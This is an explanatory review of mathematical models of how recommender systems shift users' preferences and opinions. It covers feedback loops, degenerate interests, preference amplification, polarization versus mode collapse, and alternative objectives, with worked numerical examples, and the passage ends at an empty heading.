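# Formal models of how recommender systems change user preferences, and their use in forecasting effects on society

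## What a recommender system does and how its effect on users is modelled

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each user of an online service. Recommenders pick the next video on YouTube or TikTok, the posts in a social media feed, and the products a shop displays first. Most recommenders use a user's past behaviour to predict how that user would respond to each available item, and put the items with the best predicted responses at the top. The responses that platforms measure, such as clicks, likes, purchases and watch time, are collectively called engagement.

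What people see may also change what they like and believe. If it does, a recommender helps produce the tastes it predicts, and testing its predictive accuracy will not reveal this. Over roughly the past decade, researchers in computer science, control engineering and economics have written mathematical models of this feedback loop, mostly to work out how a different algorithm would affect users.

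### From vectors to a ranked feed

The basic technique became dominant during the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings that ran from 2006 to 2009. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes how the software assigns each user u a vector p(u), typically a list of 20 to 100 numbers, and each item i a vector q(i) of the same length. The predicted score is their inner product, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose the first entry runs from horror to romance and the second from drama to comedy. For a user at (0.9, −0.2), a romantic film at (0.8, 0.1) scores 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70, while a horror film at (−0.7, 0.3) scores −0.69. In practice, an algorithm fits these numbers to past behaviour, and the entries rarely have such clear meanings.

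Large platforms now compute the vectors with two neural networks, one for users and one for items (a "two-tower" model). The inner product is fast enough to screen millions of items within milliseconds, and a slower, more accurate network then scores the remaining items. *UniPinRec* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages at the image-sharing service Pinterest. Retrieval cuts millions of items to thousands, ranking scores hundreds with richer information, and a last step blends the results into a page. The paper's own system runs retrieval and ranking from one shared network. *OneTrans-V2* (2026) goes further, putting retrieval and two rounds of ranking into a single model for the shopping recommender of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

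To rank posts, a recommender system needs a rule for weighing one kind of engagement against another. X (2026) describes a simple one in the documentation published with the code of its main feed. A neural network predicts the probability that the user will like a post, reply to it, linger on it, block its author and so on. The post's score is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by a weight, which is negative for actions such as blocking. The weights strongly affect the ranking, but outsiders often cannot see them. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the company's 2025 code and found all 30 ranking weights set to a placeholder of zero. X published weights in August 2026, and according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), the weight on replies fell from 13.5 to 5.0.

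Cutting the weight on replies can reorder a feed. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5 and a like had a weight of 0.5. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, while post B has a 30% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply. Under the old weights, A ranks higher, with a score of 0.32 to B's 0.22. If the reply weight is cut to 5 and the like weight stays the same, B ranks higher, with 0.175 to A's 0.15. The user and the predictions are unchanged, but the feed differs because the cut changed the policy, which is the rule a recommender uses to choose the next items from its information about a user.

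The system is then trained on users' responses. *OneMall* (2026) describes how the Chinese video company Kuaishou creates a training example each time its app shows a user an item, labelled with what the user did. Pinterest's examples include the items that users ignored. *CS3* (2026) notes that when training is continuous, new feedback keeps changing the data the model learns from. This closes a feedback loop in which recommendations affect the behaviour that determines later recommendations. The loop provides no data on how users would respond to items they were never shown.

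### Exposure, behaviour, preference and opinion

People often confuse four quantities when they argue about recommender systems. Exposure is what the feed displays. Behaviour is what the user does in response, and engagement is the part of behaviour that the platform records. A preference is a hidden quantity that determines how much the user values an item now. An opinion is the user's position on an issue, usually modelled as a point on a line.

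The platform's logs record only what users were shown and what they did. The user vector p(u) is an estimate of a user's preferences, and it can change a lot while the preferences themselves stay the same, simply because the software has gathered more data. Preferences also differ from opinions, since someone may enjoy watching politicians they would never vote for. Modellers do not always separate the two. De Pasquale and colleagues, for example, use a single number for a user's "level of interest or agreement" with a topic. That is fine for illustrating a mechanism, but a forecast that people will watch more political video does not imply that their politics will change.

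### The coupled system

Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, proposed a common language for these models. They describe the user with two equations:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

y(t) = g(x(t), u(t), w(t))

Here x is the user's internal state, such as a preference or an opinion; u is the input, the recommended item; w is a disturbance that covers chance and outside events; and y is the output, the user's observed behaviour. The state update function f determines how the user changes after seeing an item. The measurement equation g relates the hidden state to the behaviour that a platform can record.

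The recommender has its own pair of equations. Its state might be its current estimate of the user's interests, and its output is the next recommendation. The two systems are coupled because each one's output is the other's input. The recommendation goes into the user's equations, and the resulting click or watch time goes into the recommender's next update.

Dean and colleagues also require that the user's state respond to the recommendations. This excludes models with fixed tastes, even though feeds can narrow in those models too. Ordinary recommenders also assume that a user's preferences are fixed, and try to estimate them. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analysed how an algorithm built on that assumption performs when users' tastes drift toward whatever it recommends, and how it affects those tastes. Under certain conditions the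 algorithm still learns the population's preferences correctly. But the more it favours its current best guess over trying other items, the more it can polarize the preferences it is learning.

### A worked example: boredom

Dean and colleagues illustrate the framework with a user who watches one video per time step. The state x is the user's attention span, and the input is the quality of the video, q. Half of the attention fades at each step and quality replenishes it:

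x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + q

Watch time is q·x(t). No starting value is specified, so this example starts with x = 1 at the first video, leaves out the noise, and compares a feed of quality 0.8 with one of quality 0.4.

| Video | Attention (q = 0.8) | Watch time (q = 0.8) | Attention (q = 0.4) | Watch time (q = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
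| 3 | 1.45 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 0.34 |

On the first video, doubling the quality doubles the watch time. By the third, the better feed gets 3.4 times the watch time of the other. If both feeds continue, attention settles where x = 0.5x + q, so x = 2q. Watch time then settles at 2q², which is 1.28 for the better feed and 0.32 for the other, a factor of four. A platform that compared the feeds on a single video would find only a factor of two, because the rest of the difference comes from a change in the user.

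The example also shows why the hidden state is hard to infer. A watch time of 1.04 fits a video of quality 0.8 and an attention span of 1.3 just as well as a video of quality 1.04 and an attention span of 1. Without a separate measure of quality, there is no way to tell from the data which explanation is right. This is the problem of identification, and it is much worse in models with more hidden parts.

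### Four uses, and the case for simple models

Dean and colleagues name four uses for such models. Researchers can specify an interaction in enough detail to program it, for instance as a simulator for training recommenders. They can monitor a live platform by estimating the model's parameters from its data, which may also show that the model is wrong. In 2023, for example, Leqi and others tested the common assumption that a user's enjoyment of a type of item stays fixed, and found that it failed. Researchers can also anticipate how a new algorithm would affect users or society, and try to control those effects by redesigning the algorithm or informing public policy. Dean and colleagues reviewed the work on content recommendation and found much work on anticipating and controlling effects but little on specifying interactions or monitoring platforms, so the field has produced more forecasts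 than measurements to check them against.

Each use calls for a different kind of model. A simulator needs every detail specified, and monitoring needs measurable quantities. For anticipating effects, Dean and colleagues consider simplicity critical, because a simple model focuses on the main factors and shows which of them drives a result. In the boredom example, a line of algebra shows that the extra factor of two comes from the q in the state update. The 0.5 affects how much people watch and how quickly they settle at that level, but changing it leaves the long-run ratio at four. A detailed simulator could produce the same curves without showing what caused them.

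Nobody estimated the 0.5 from data, and a different formula for attention could give a different ratio. Dean and colleagues warn that an intervention designed around an exact formula may fail if the formula is wrong. A simple model gives better evidence that a mechanism could operate, and in which direction, than of how large its effect would be.

### Counterfactuals and baselines

Anticipating an effect requires counterfactual analysis, which compares what happens to users under one policy with what would have happened to the same users under another policy or condition, called the baseline.

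An opinion model that De Pasquale and colleagues use makes this concrete. A user's opinion x lies between 0 and 1, each item has a stance r in the same range, and the opinion moves part of the way toward the item:

x(t+1) = (1 − α)·x(t) + α·r(t)

The policy shows items with stance 1 to users whose opinion is above 0.5 and items with stance 0 to everyone else. If α is 0.2 and a user's opinion starts at 0.6, it reaches 0.795 after three items. If the same user instead sees three items from a random feed, with stances spread evenly from 0 to 1, their opinion ends at 0.551 on average. The policy's effect relative to this baseline is 0.244.

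If the baseline is instead a feed that always matches the user's current opinion, the user stays at 0.6 and the effect of the same policy shrinks to 0.195. Both figures are correct, but for different questions, and choosing between the questions is partly a value judgement. The model can show what happens to the same user under both feeds, but no one on a real platform can experience both, so researchers there have to compare groups of people.

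### Myopic and long-horizon policies

A myopic policy maximizes the immediate response and ignores how recommendations affect later preferences, while a long-horizon policy maximizes total engagement over many steps. De Pasquale and colleagues write the long-horizon problem as maximizing a weighted sum of payoffs, subject to the equation for how users change. The payoff t steps ahead has weight γ^t, with γ usually between 0 and 1. When γ = 0, only the first payoff counts, so the policy is myopic.

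A variation on the boredom example, with two kinds of video, shows how the two differ. Clickbait yields a watch time of 1.2 times the user's attention and replenishes attention by 0.2. A good video yields 0.8 times attention and replenishes it by 0.8. A myopic policy always picks clickbait, because it yields more watch time at any level of attention. Over three videos, this gives a total watch time of 1.20 + 0.84 + 0.66 = 2.70, while three good videos would give 3.00. The best plan is two good videos followed by clickbait, which gives 0.80 + 1.04 + 1.74 = 3.58.

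Under the last plan, the recommender showed the viewer better videos early on, but only to build up attention it could use at the end. A long-horizon policy accounts for its effect on the user, but whether the user benefits depends on what the policy maximizes.

Such policies usually come from reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error according to the rewards it earns. Lankireddy and colleagues point out that these recommenders treat preferences as states that change over time. In 2026, De Pasquale and colleagues judged that these methods were still largely experimental and not yet widely deployed in production. For most platforms today, the more realistic concern is therefore that a system changes its users without planning to, because its objective doesn't track the change.

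### The framework in 2026

The most active recent work treats recommendation as a problem in control theory, the branch of engineering that steers systems through feedback, as a thermostat does. De Pasquale and colleagues model users, creators and the recommender as one coupled system, because creators also respond to what the algorithm promotes and may leave if it hides them.

Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, ask whether a platform could include the side effects of its recommendations in its objective and compute the best policy. In their model, four things influence each opinion: the user's neighbours, the user's inner beliefs, the user's views on related topics, and the recommended stance. The objective rewards agreement between recommendation and opinion, as a proxy for engagement. It penalizes polarization,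 strong or frequent recommendations, and departure from the opinions that users would settle on without the recommender's steering. It also penalizes showing neighbours very different things and recommending stances far from a user's current view.

Whether this works depends on the weights. For one user and one topic, and without the penalty on far-off stances, their condition reduces to

p + d > e² / (4k)

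where e is the weight on engagement, p the weight on polarization, d the weight on departure from the baseline and k the weight on strong recommendations. Because e enters as a square, a platform that doubles its weight on engagement needs four times the combined penalty on polarization and departure to stay safe. Once the condition fails, the usual guarantees lapse. There may be no best policy at all, or the "optimal" policy may drive opinions away without limit, even though the same opinions would settle down if left alone. Adding a polarization penalty to an engagement objective is therefore no safeguard in itself, at least in this model; the penalty has to be large enough.

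*Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) stays within the safe range set by such conditions and examines how much performance a recommender loses when it relies on more local information about users. A platform cannot learn its own values of e, p or α from any of this work. According to De Pasquale and colleagues, the field's main obstacles include the scarcity of validated models and the difficulty of getting data that follow the same users over time and show how a different feed would have affected them.

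## Interest that grows with each click: models from DeepMind and Facebook

A simple way to model a recommender that changes its users is to assume that people like an item slightly more each time they click on it and slightly less each time they pass it by. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, worked out the consequences in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019). Two years later, researchers at Harvard and Facebook put a similar assumption into a more realistic recommender, then ran a test on Facebook users. In both models tastes become extreme, though more slowly and with more exceptions than the main results suggest.

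### One step up or one step down

In the DeepMind model, a user has a level of interest μ in each item, where an item can be a single video or a whole category. Interest can take any value, positive or negative. When the recommender shows an item, the user clicks on it with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

This S-shaped curve, called the sigmoid, gives 50% at zero interest and approaches 0% or 100% at the extremes. Interest in an item in the feed rises by a fixed amount δ if the user clicks on it and falls by δ if they don't. Interest in items that the feed leaves out doesn't change.

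The expected change from one showing is therefore

p·δ − (1 − p)·δ = δ(2p − 1)

With δ = 0.01, this gives:

| Interest | Click probability | Expected change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | +0.0046 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.269 | −0.0046 |

When interest is above zero, the user clicks more often than not and interest tends to grow, which makes the next click more likely. Below zero, interest tends to fall in the same self-reinforcing way. Luck can decide the direction only when interest is close to zero. If the feed keeps showing the item, a user who starts at 0.1 has about an 84% chance of ending up with ever-growing interest, and one who starts at 0.2 has about a 98% chance. Interest takes about 490 showings to grow from 1 to 5, where the user clicks 99% of the time.

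### Weak and strong degeneracy

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate when they move arbitrarily far from where they started. To measure the distance, they square the change in the user's interest in each item, add up the squares and take the square root. Interests are weakly degenerate if this distance is certain to exceed any given limit eventually, even if it later shrinks, and strongly degenerate if it is also certain to stay above that limit from some point on.

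Their first theorem concerns an item that the feed keeps showing forever. Suppose interest at or above some threshold always has a chance of rising, and interest at or below it always has a chance of falling. If these chances also vary continuously with the level of interest, the user's interest is weakly degenerate. This is because within any fixed range there is some small chance of a run of moves long enough to leave it, and with unlimited showings such a run will happen.

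These conditions are very mild. Even someone whose interest goes up or down by 0.01 on a coin toss, regardless of what they click, meets them, so weak degeneracy is not evidence of a feedback loop.

The second theorem also requires that no single change in interest exceeds a fixed size, and that the expected change stays above some positive amount when interest is very high and below some negative amount when it is very low. Interest then goes to plus or minus infinity for good. The click model meets both conditions when δ is positive, because the expected change approaches δ at high interest and −δ at low interest.

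In their simulation, however, Jiang and colleagues draw a separate δ between −0.01 and 0.01 for each item, and state that, by the second theorem, interest goes to infinity for every item. This is wrong for the roughly half of items with a negative δ, where a click lowers interest and a pass raises it. With δ = −0.01, the expected change in interest is −0.0046 at an interest of 1 and +0.0046 at −1, so interest tends to drift back toward zero and the second theorem doesn't apply.

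The first theorem still holds, but only technically, because getting from zero to an interest of 1 would take more than 10^20 showings on average. Users with a negative δ in effect get bored of whatever they click on. The mistake has little effect on the simulation, because the changes in interest that distinguish the recommenders come from items with a positive δ.

### Five recommenders compared

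The main simulation has 100 items, of which the feed shows five at each of 5,000 steps. Initial interests are random numbers between −1 and 1. Jiang and colleagues averaged 30 runs for each of five recommenders and measured how far interests had moved per step. From fastest to slowest, they were:

1. The Optimal Oracle, which knows every δ and shows the five items with the largest.
2. The Oracle, which knows the user's current interests and shows the five highest.
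3. Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible click rate for each item from its record so far and shows the five highest draws.
4. Upper confidence bound (UCB), which ranks items by click record plus a bonus for those it has seldom shown, and tries every new item first.
5. A random feed.

The Optimal Oracle was fastest by far. Its name is a little misleading, since it ignores whether the user likes an item. If interest starts out negative and δ is large, showing the item repeatedly drives interest down further and the clicks stop, so this policy can't be maximizing long-term engagement, although the paper says it does.

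A random feed still moves interests, because they move each time an item is shown. By the paper's long-run formulas, interests in items with a positive δ move by about 0.021 per step under the Optimal Oracle and about 0.002 under the random feed.

Exploration means showing items that the recommender is unsure about, to learn more about them. It generally slows the drift by spreading recommendations over more items. But when Jiang and colleagues added a little random noise to the Oracle's rankings, interests moved faster, because the noise led the Oracle to show items with a larger δ than the initial favourites. Beyond a certain level, adding more noise slowed the movement.

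The other remedy is a growing catalogue. Suppose a platform wants to move a user's interest in any item by no more than 0.5. With δ = 0.01, it can show each item 50 times. If it fills five slots per step, it uses up 50 showings in ten steps, so it needs a new item every ten steps, indefinitely. If the catalogue grows more slowly than in proportion to time, some item's showings must eventually exceed any cap. In simulations of 10,000 steps, proportional growth stopped the degeneration under the random feed, UCB and Thompson sampling, but not under either oracle, because a new item only helps if the recommender shows it.

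I would expect this remedy to work much less well in practice, because it depends on new items being new to the user.

In the model, interest in one football video doesn't carry over to the next. But a real feed could show a fan 5,000 football videos without repeating any.

Platforms have commercial reasons to explore anyway. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, reserved slots for new and little-seen videos on one of the largest short-video platforms. About 48% more videos went on to receive over 10,000 positive interactions within three months, after the extra exposure had ended. In a separate six-week test of another exploration method, users responded positively to 1.25% more topics. Both tests measured engagement, but neither measured whether users' existing interests grew more slowly.

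### Does the recommender only set the pace?

Jiang and colleagues conclude that whether interests degenerate depends on the user's internal dynamics, and that a recommender can only speed up or slow down the process. They cite as support a 2015 study of Facebook by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, who found that users' own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did.

As an exception, the same analysis shows that a recommender can prevent degeneration altogether by showing each item only a limited number of times. The claim also covers only whether interests run away, not which ones do. A user might start with an interest of 1 in both cooking and gambling videos, and a δ of 0.01 for each. After about 490 cooking videos, interest in cooking is around 5 and interest in gambling is still 1. If the feed shows gambling videos instead, the result is the reverse. The user's dynamics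 are identical in both cases, so the difference in interests comes from what the recommender showed.

The dynamics are an assumption. In a simpler version of the model, each showing changes interest μ by kμ + b. Interest grows exponentially if k is positive, but settles at a stable level if k is between −2 and 0. Data are needed to choose between these cases, but when Jiang and colleagues tried their models on MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, the results were inconclusive and depended on how they measured interest.

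### Facebook's model

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues objected that in the DeepMind model, a user's reaction to one item gives no information about similar items, though recommenders rely on such information. Their recommender scores items by matrix factorization, the vector method from the Netflix Prize. The predicted probability that the user will like an item is the sigmoid of its score s. The feed picks items at random with probability proportional to e^(βs), so when β is high, it nearly always picks the highest-scoring items. After each response, the system adjusts the user's vector to reduce its prediction error.

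The user, meanwhile, likes high-scoring items somewhat more often than predicted and low-scoring items somewhat less often:

true probability = σ(s) + γ·a(s)·r(s), with r(s) = 2.33·s·e^(−s²)

Here σ is the sigmoid, γ is the user's sensitivity, between 0 and 1, and a(s) is the smaller of σ(s) and 1 − σ(s), which keeps the result a valid probability. With γ = 0.5 and a score of 1, the system predicts a 73% chance of a like, but the true chance is 85%. The system therefore raises the score, and the true chance again exceeds the prediction. At a score of −1, the prediction is 27% and the true chance is 15%, so the system lowers the score.

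Preferences amplify in this model if the items' vectors span the whole feature space, meaning the catalogue varies along every dimension of taste the system represents. The only resting point is then a user vector of zero, which describes someone indifferent to everything. From any other starting point, each expected update lengthens the vector.

The proof gives no rate of growth, and growth can become so slow that it has practically stopped. For a single item with a vector of length 1, a learning rate of 1 and γ = 0.5, each showing raises the score by an expected 0.115 when the score is 1, by 0.005 when it is 2, and by 0.00002 when it is 3. At a score of 3, the predicted chance of a like is 95%, and raising the score by another point would take about 49,000 showings even if growth slowed no further.

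Kalimeris and colleagues also state that when item features are uncorrelated, every nonzero score moves further from zero. Their proof works only if there are no more items than feature dimensions, and real catalogues have far more. With more items, a recommender that favours one item can turn the user's vector enough to flip a nearly neutral score from positive to negative. Their simulations, which used 15 dimensions, support a weaker claim about averages. On synthetic catalogues and on film and music ratings, the average chance of a like rose toward 1 for items with positive scores and fell toward 0 for the rest.

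They then simulated a catalogue of 100,000 items and users who leaned toward problematic content. Even when they cut such content from 1% of the catalogue to 0.1%, these users' chance of seeing it kept rising, because ordinary items with similar features led them to it. Removing most of the content for everyone therefore did little for the users most drawn to it, so the researchers proposed demoting it specifically for those users. In the simulation, they did this by slowing the system's updates to the user's vector, which reduced the amplification.

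That success comes partly from the model's assumptions. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* that in this model the system's estimate of a user's preferences directly affects the true preferences, which may get the causation wrong. If an engineer reset the system's vector for a user to zero, the formula implies that the user would immediately have a 50% chance of liking any item. For the same reason, the user's tastes change more slowly in the model when the system learns more slowly.

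### The test on Facebook

For the platform test, Kalimeris and colleagues lowered scores instead, because changing how a live system learns was not feasible. A classifier estimated the probability that a video contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allow. The researchers selected users for whom such videos made up, on average, more than 25% of what they saw over a week. For the treatment group, the recommender multiplied the scores of these videos by 0.1. The test ran for three weeks, with about 37,000 users each in the treatment and control groups.

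Both groups saw about the same amount of this content at the start. The treated users then saw progressively less, and the difference was statistically significant. Their overall interactions, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%. Facebook's summary of the research gives the increase as 2%, without the "up to". The researchers published no margin of error for this figure and didn't describe how they assigned users to the groups.

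A 90% cut in scores should lower exposure even if tastes stay the same, so the drop in exposure is not evidence of a change in taste. The rise in engagement, however, fits the model badly. In the model, users with amplified tastes like nearly all of these videos, so replacing those videos should reduce likes. The increase suggests that the recommender had overestimated how much of this content people wanted, or that they had grown tired of it. Kalimeris and colleagues take it as evidence that such echo chambers can give users a bad experience, and they may well be right. To detect a preference shift, they would have needed to restore the original scores afterwards and check whether treated users now clicked on these videos less often per showing than the control group did.

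### Interest without a ceiling

Curmei and colleagues also criticize the DeepMind model for predicting unbounded interest, which they consider implausible. The lack of a bound is partly due to the choice of scale, since Jiang and colleagues show that their results also hold on a scale with finite ends. The prediction that users can end up clicking almost every time is harder to defend, because real people rarely click on every video about a subject, however much they like it. Over 5,000 steps, interest in an item can rise by as much as 50, but a user whose interest is 5 already clicks 99% of the time, so much of the measured "speed" is change that would make no visible difference to behaviour.

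In both models, interests don't fade while the feed shows other things, and users have no way to resist the feed's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who resist by consuming less recommended content to limit how far their opinions drift.

Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, a group that includes two of the Facebook authors, added a pull back toward the user's original tastes:

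new taste = β·(original taste) + α·(item consumed) + (1 − α − β)·(current taste)

Here β is the strength of the pull, unrelated to the β in the Facebook model. If someone consumes the same item over and over, their taste now settles at a fixed point, a fraction α/(α + β) of the way from their original taste to the item. With the paper's usual values for harmless items, α = 0.5 and β = 0.15, that fraction is 77%.

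In this model, the platform never recommends harmful items, but users can find them elsewhere. If users' tastes are fixed, adding a penalty for harm to the platform's objective doesn't change which recommendations are best, because the feed most likely to be clicked is also the one that best keeps users from looking elsewhere. Once the pull changes users' tastes, the platform can do better by planning for that change. In a simulation with action films, where "harmful" meant a severe parental rating, a policy that planned for changing tastes had a click probability of 0.81 and a harm probability of 0.055, compared with 0.78 and 0.071 for a policy that assumed fixed tastes. The film data are real, but the users' reactions are simulated, and Chee and colleagues chose the strength of the pull themselves.

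## Tastes that move toward liked content: the Dean and Morgenstern model

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, studied a model in which each item moves a person's taste as a whole, toward the item if the person likes it and away from it if they don't. In the DeepMind model, by contrast, clicking on one football video has no effect on a user's interest in the next one.

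This tendency to be receptive to what one already agrees with and to react against the rest is called biased assimilation. In *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (2012), Dandekar, Goel and Lee had earlier applied the idea to a recommender of "red" and "blue" books, where a biased reader's chance of accepting a book depends on how many books of that colour they already own. Dean and Morgenstern instead took their rule from *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* (2019), in which Hązła, Jin and colleagues designed it for political campaigns and advertising.

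### The update rule

The user's taste p and each item q are lists of numbers, scaled so that each list has length 1. Their inner product p·q, here called the match, then lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposites. The match is also the rating or watch time that the platform observes, sometimes with noise. After the user sees an item, the taste changes in two steps:

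p̃ = p + η(p·q)q

new p = p̃ / (length of p̃)

The number η is the user's sensitivity. The first step adds some of the item to the taste, in proportion to the match, or subtracts it if the match is negative. The second step restores the length to 1, so a stronger taste for one thing leaves less room for everything else. Hązła and colleagues justify this by arguing that each person has a fixed "budget of importance" to divide among topics.

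Suppose the feed keeps repeating one item. The taste has a part that points along the item, whose size is the match m, and a part at right angles to it, whose size is √(1 − m²). Each showing multiplies the part along the item by 1 + η and leaves the other part alone. Rescaling shrinks both equally, so the ratio √(1 − m²)/m falls by a factor of 1 + η each time. Squaring the ratio gives 1/m² − 1, and therefore, after t showings,

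1/m(t)² − 1 = (1 + η)^(−2t) · (1/m(0)² − 1)

Dean and Morgenstern's Proposition 1 prints the exponent as −t when η is fixed, but their proof gives −2t, which is correct. With η = 0.1, the match develops like this:

| Showings | Start at 0.9 | Start at 0.5 | Start at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

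A user who starts at −0.5 goes the other way at the same speed, reaching −0.97 after 20 showings. At exactly 0, nothing happens.

Dean and Morgenstern also consider users who become less sensitive over time, with η falling roughly as 1/t. The user's tastes still converge to the repeated item, because the sum of the steps 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on grows without limit.

### Why engagement is a poor guide

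The best possible match is 1, so a platform's loss on each recommendation is 1 minus the match. Dean and Morgenstern prove that if the platform keeps recommending a single item that the user likes even slightly, the total loss never exceeds a fixed amount, however long the feed runs.

With η = 0.1, the total shortfall from a perfect match of 1 is about 0.6 for an item that starts at a match of 0.9, and about 4.5 for one that starts at 0.5. Over 1,000 showings, the average match is 0.999 for the first item and 0.995 for the second, a difference that a platform would struggle to notice. But the user's final taste has a match of 0.9 with their original taste in the first case and only 0.5 in the second.

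The platform doesn't need to know much about the user. It can take two items that point in roughly opposite directions, show one for a while, and switch if the ratings are mostly negative. A bad first choice does little harm, because a disliked item pushes the user's tastes away from it and they still like the alternative. High engagement in this model means that the user's tastes match the feed, but it gives almost no indication of whether the tastes or the feed changed.

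### The same psychology with common and personalized content

Hązła and colleagues assumed that everyone sees the same content, as with a newspaper front page or a national advertising campaign. Dean and Morgenstern kept the same assumptions about how content changes tastes, but let the content differ between users. A small example shows how much this matters. Tastes are directions in a plane, η is 0.1, and the catalogue has items at 0°, 60° and 120°. In one case everyone repeatedly sees the item at 0°, and in the other each user sees the item nearest to their taste.

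| Original taste | Common item, after 20 showings | Common item, eventually | Nearest item, after 20 showings | Nearest item, eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 3° | 0° | 3° | 0° |
| 40° | 7° | 0° | 57° | 60° |
| 80° | 40° | 0° | 63° | 60° |
| 100° | 140° | 180° | 117° | 120° |

Common content splits the population into two opposite poles. The users at 80° and 100° start close together, but one slightly likes the item and the other slightly dislikes it, so they end up as opposites. Personalized content instead gathers users around the nearest item until they share the same taste. The users at 40° and 80° become identical, and those at 80° and 100° are not driven to opposite poles. Dean and Morgenstern call this local loss of variety "mode collapse".

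The two poles form even when the common content varies. Hązła and colleagues prove that if everyone sees the same sequence of randomly chosen items, any two people end up either agreeing on everything or disagreeing on everything. On average, a random item leaves the angle between two people's opinions unchanged, but the angle keeps fluctuating until it reaches 0° or 180°. Two people who start 60° apart therefore have a one in three chance of ending up as opposites. If the initial opinions are spread symmetrically, the two camps are about equal in size.

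In *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics*, Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2021) extended the analysis to a broader class of models and found that the strict two-camp result can fail. It fails, for example, when a feed picks at random between two unrelated items. People who agree about one item and disagree about the other then keep alternating between near-agreement and near-opposition, depending on which item the feed has shown more often. Dean and Morgenstern add that it is unclear whether the strict result holds when sensitivity fades over time.

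The forecast for a personalized feed depends heavily on which items are available, so these results don't mean that personalization protects a society from polarization. If the catalogue contained only two opposite items, giving each user the nearest one would produce the same two poles.

The two forecasts also rest on different psychological assumptions. Mode collapse requires only attraction, because users never see anything they dislike. The forecast of two poles also requires repulsion, because if disliked items had no effect, a common item would attract the people who liked it and leave the rest where they were. The evidence for repulsion is mixed. Hązła and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Bail and others in which social media users followed accounts with opposing views and often became more extreme. They also acknowledge research in which exposure to conflicting views reduced polarization.

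Their rule goes further than repulsion in general by making an item and its exact opposite interchangeable, a symmetry that *Inevitability of Polarization in Geometric Opinion Exchange* (2024) points out. Alidou, Baligács and Hązła (2025) proved in *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension* that polarization also occurs when people influence one another under this rule. It is still unknown how large the two groups would be if attraction and repulsion differed in strength.

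### Leaving tastes where they began

Since high engagement is so easy to achieve, Dean and Morgenstern propose a different goal, which they call stationary preferences. The platform scores p(t)·p(0), the match between the user's current and original tastes, and tries to keep it close to 1. (The original taste is only one possible baseline; another is how the taste would have developed without the recommender.)

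Repeatedly showing the item closest to the user's original taste fails because the user's taste moves all the way to that item. If the closest match in the catalogue is 0.9, the score settles at 0.9, and the platform loses 0.1 on every further showing.

A random mixture of items can keep a user's taste near where it started by making the items' pulls cancel out. Suppose the taste lies between two items, 10° from item A and 30° from item B. For small η, an item at angle θ pulls the taste sideways by about η·cos θ·sin θ. The pull is 0.171η for A and 0.433η for B, so the two balance at the original taste if A appears about 2.5 times as often as B, or 72% of the time. This mixture slightly lowers engagement, since the average match is 0.95, while repeating A would bring it to 1.

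The taste also has to return after chance disturbances, so balance alone isn't enough. In general, a random feed draws the taste toward the direction whose squared match with the items shown is highest on average (the dominant eigenvector of the average of qqᵀ). For the mixture of A and B, that direction is the original taste, where the average squared match is 0.91.

Now suppose the two items lie 50° away on either side of the user's original taste, and the feed shows each half the time. The pulls still cancel exactly, but the original taste scores only 0.41, while the direction at right angles to it scores 0.59. Once chance tips the user toward one item, their taste keeps moving that way. It moves past the item because by then the user dislikes the other one, which pushes their taste further away. The user ends up 90° from where they began, even though they originally quite liked both items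 and saw them equally often.

The catalogue therefore has to surround each user's taste with reasonably close items. Dean and Morgenstern turn this requirement into a test that standard optimization software can run for any taste and catalogue. They need two further conditions.

Users must become less sensitive over time for their taste to settle at the target. If η stays fixed, every item keeps shifting the taste away, so it can only stay near the target.

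The platform must also know or infer the user's original taste, but each item it shows to measure that taste also changes it. If the update rule and η are known and the ratings have no noise, ratings of enough different items can identify the original taste, at least among tastes close to it. The items must cover every dimension of taste, so a user vector of 50 numbers requires at least 50 items. Dean and Morgenstern leave the realistic case of noisy ratings to future work.

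Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total loss grows only with the logarithm of time when the mixture targets the original taste exactly and contains no items that pull against each other. But the constants in the guarantee are enormous. For the mixture of A and B, if one unspecified constant is set to the paper's upper limit, the bound on the remaining error rules nothing out until the user has seen billions of items. Dean and Morgenstern say that some of the requirements could be relaxed, and they illustrate the convergence with 100 simulated trials. The result is best read as showing that mixing can work, since it gives no useful estimate of how long that would take.

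### Harmful content and creators who adapt

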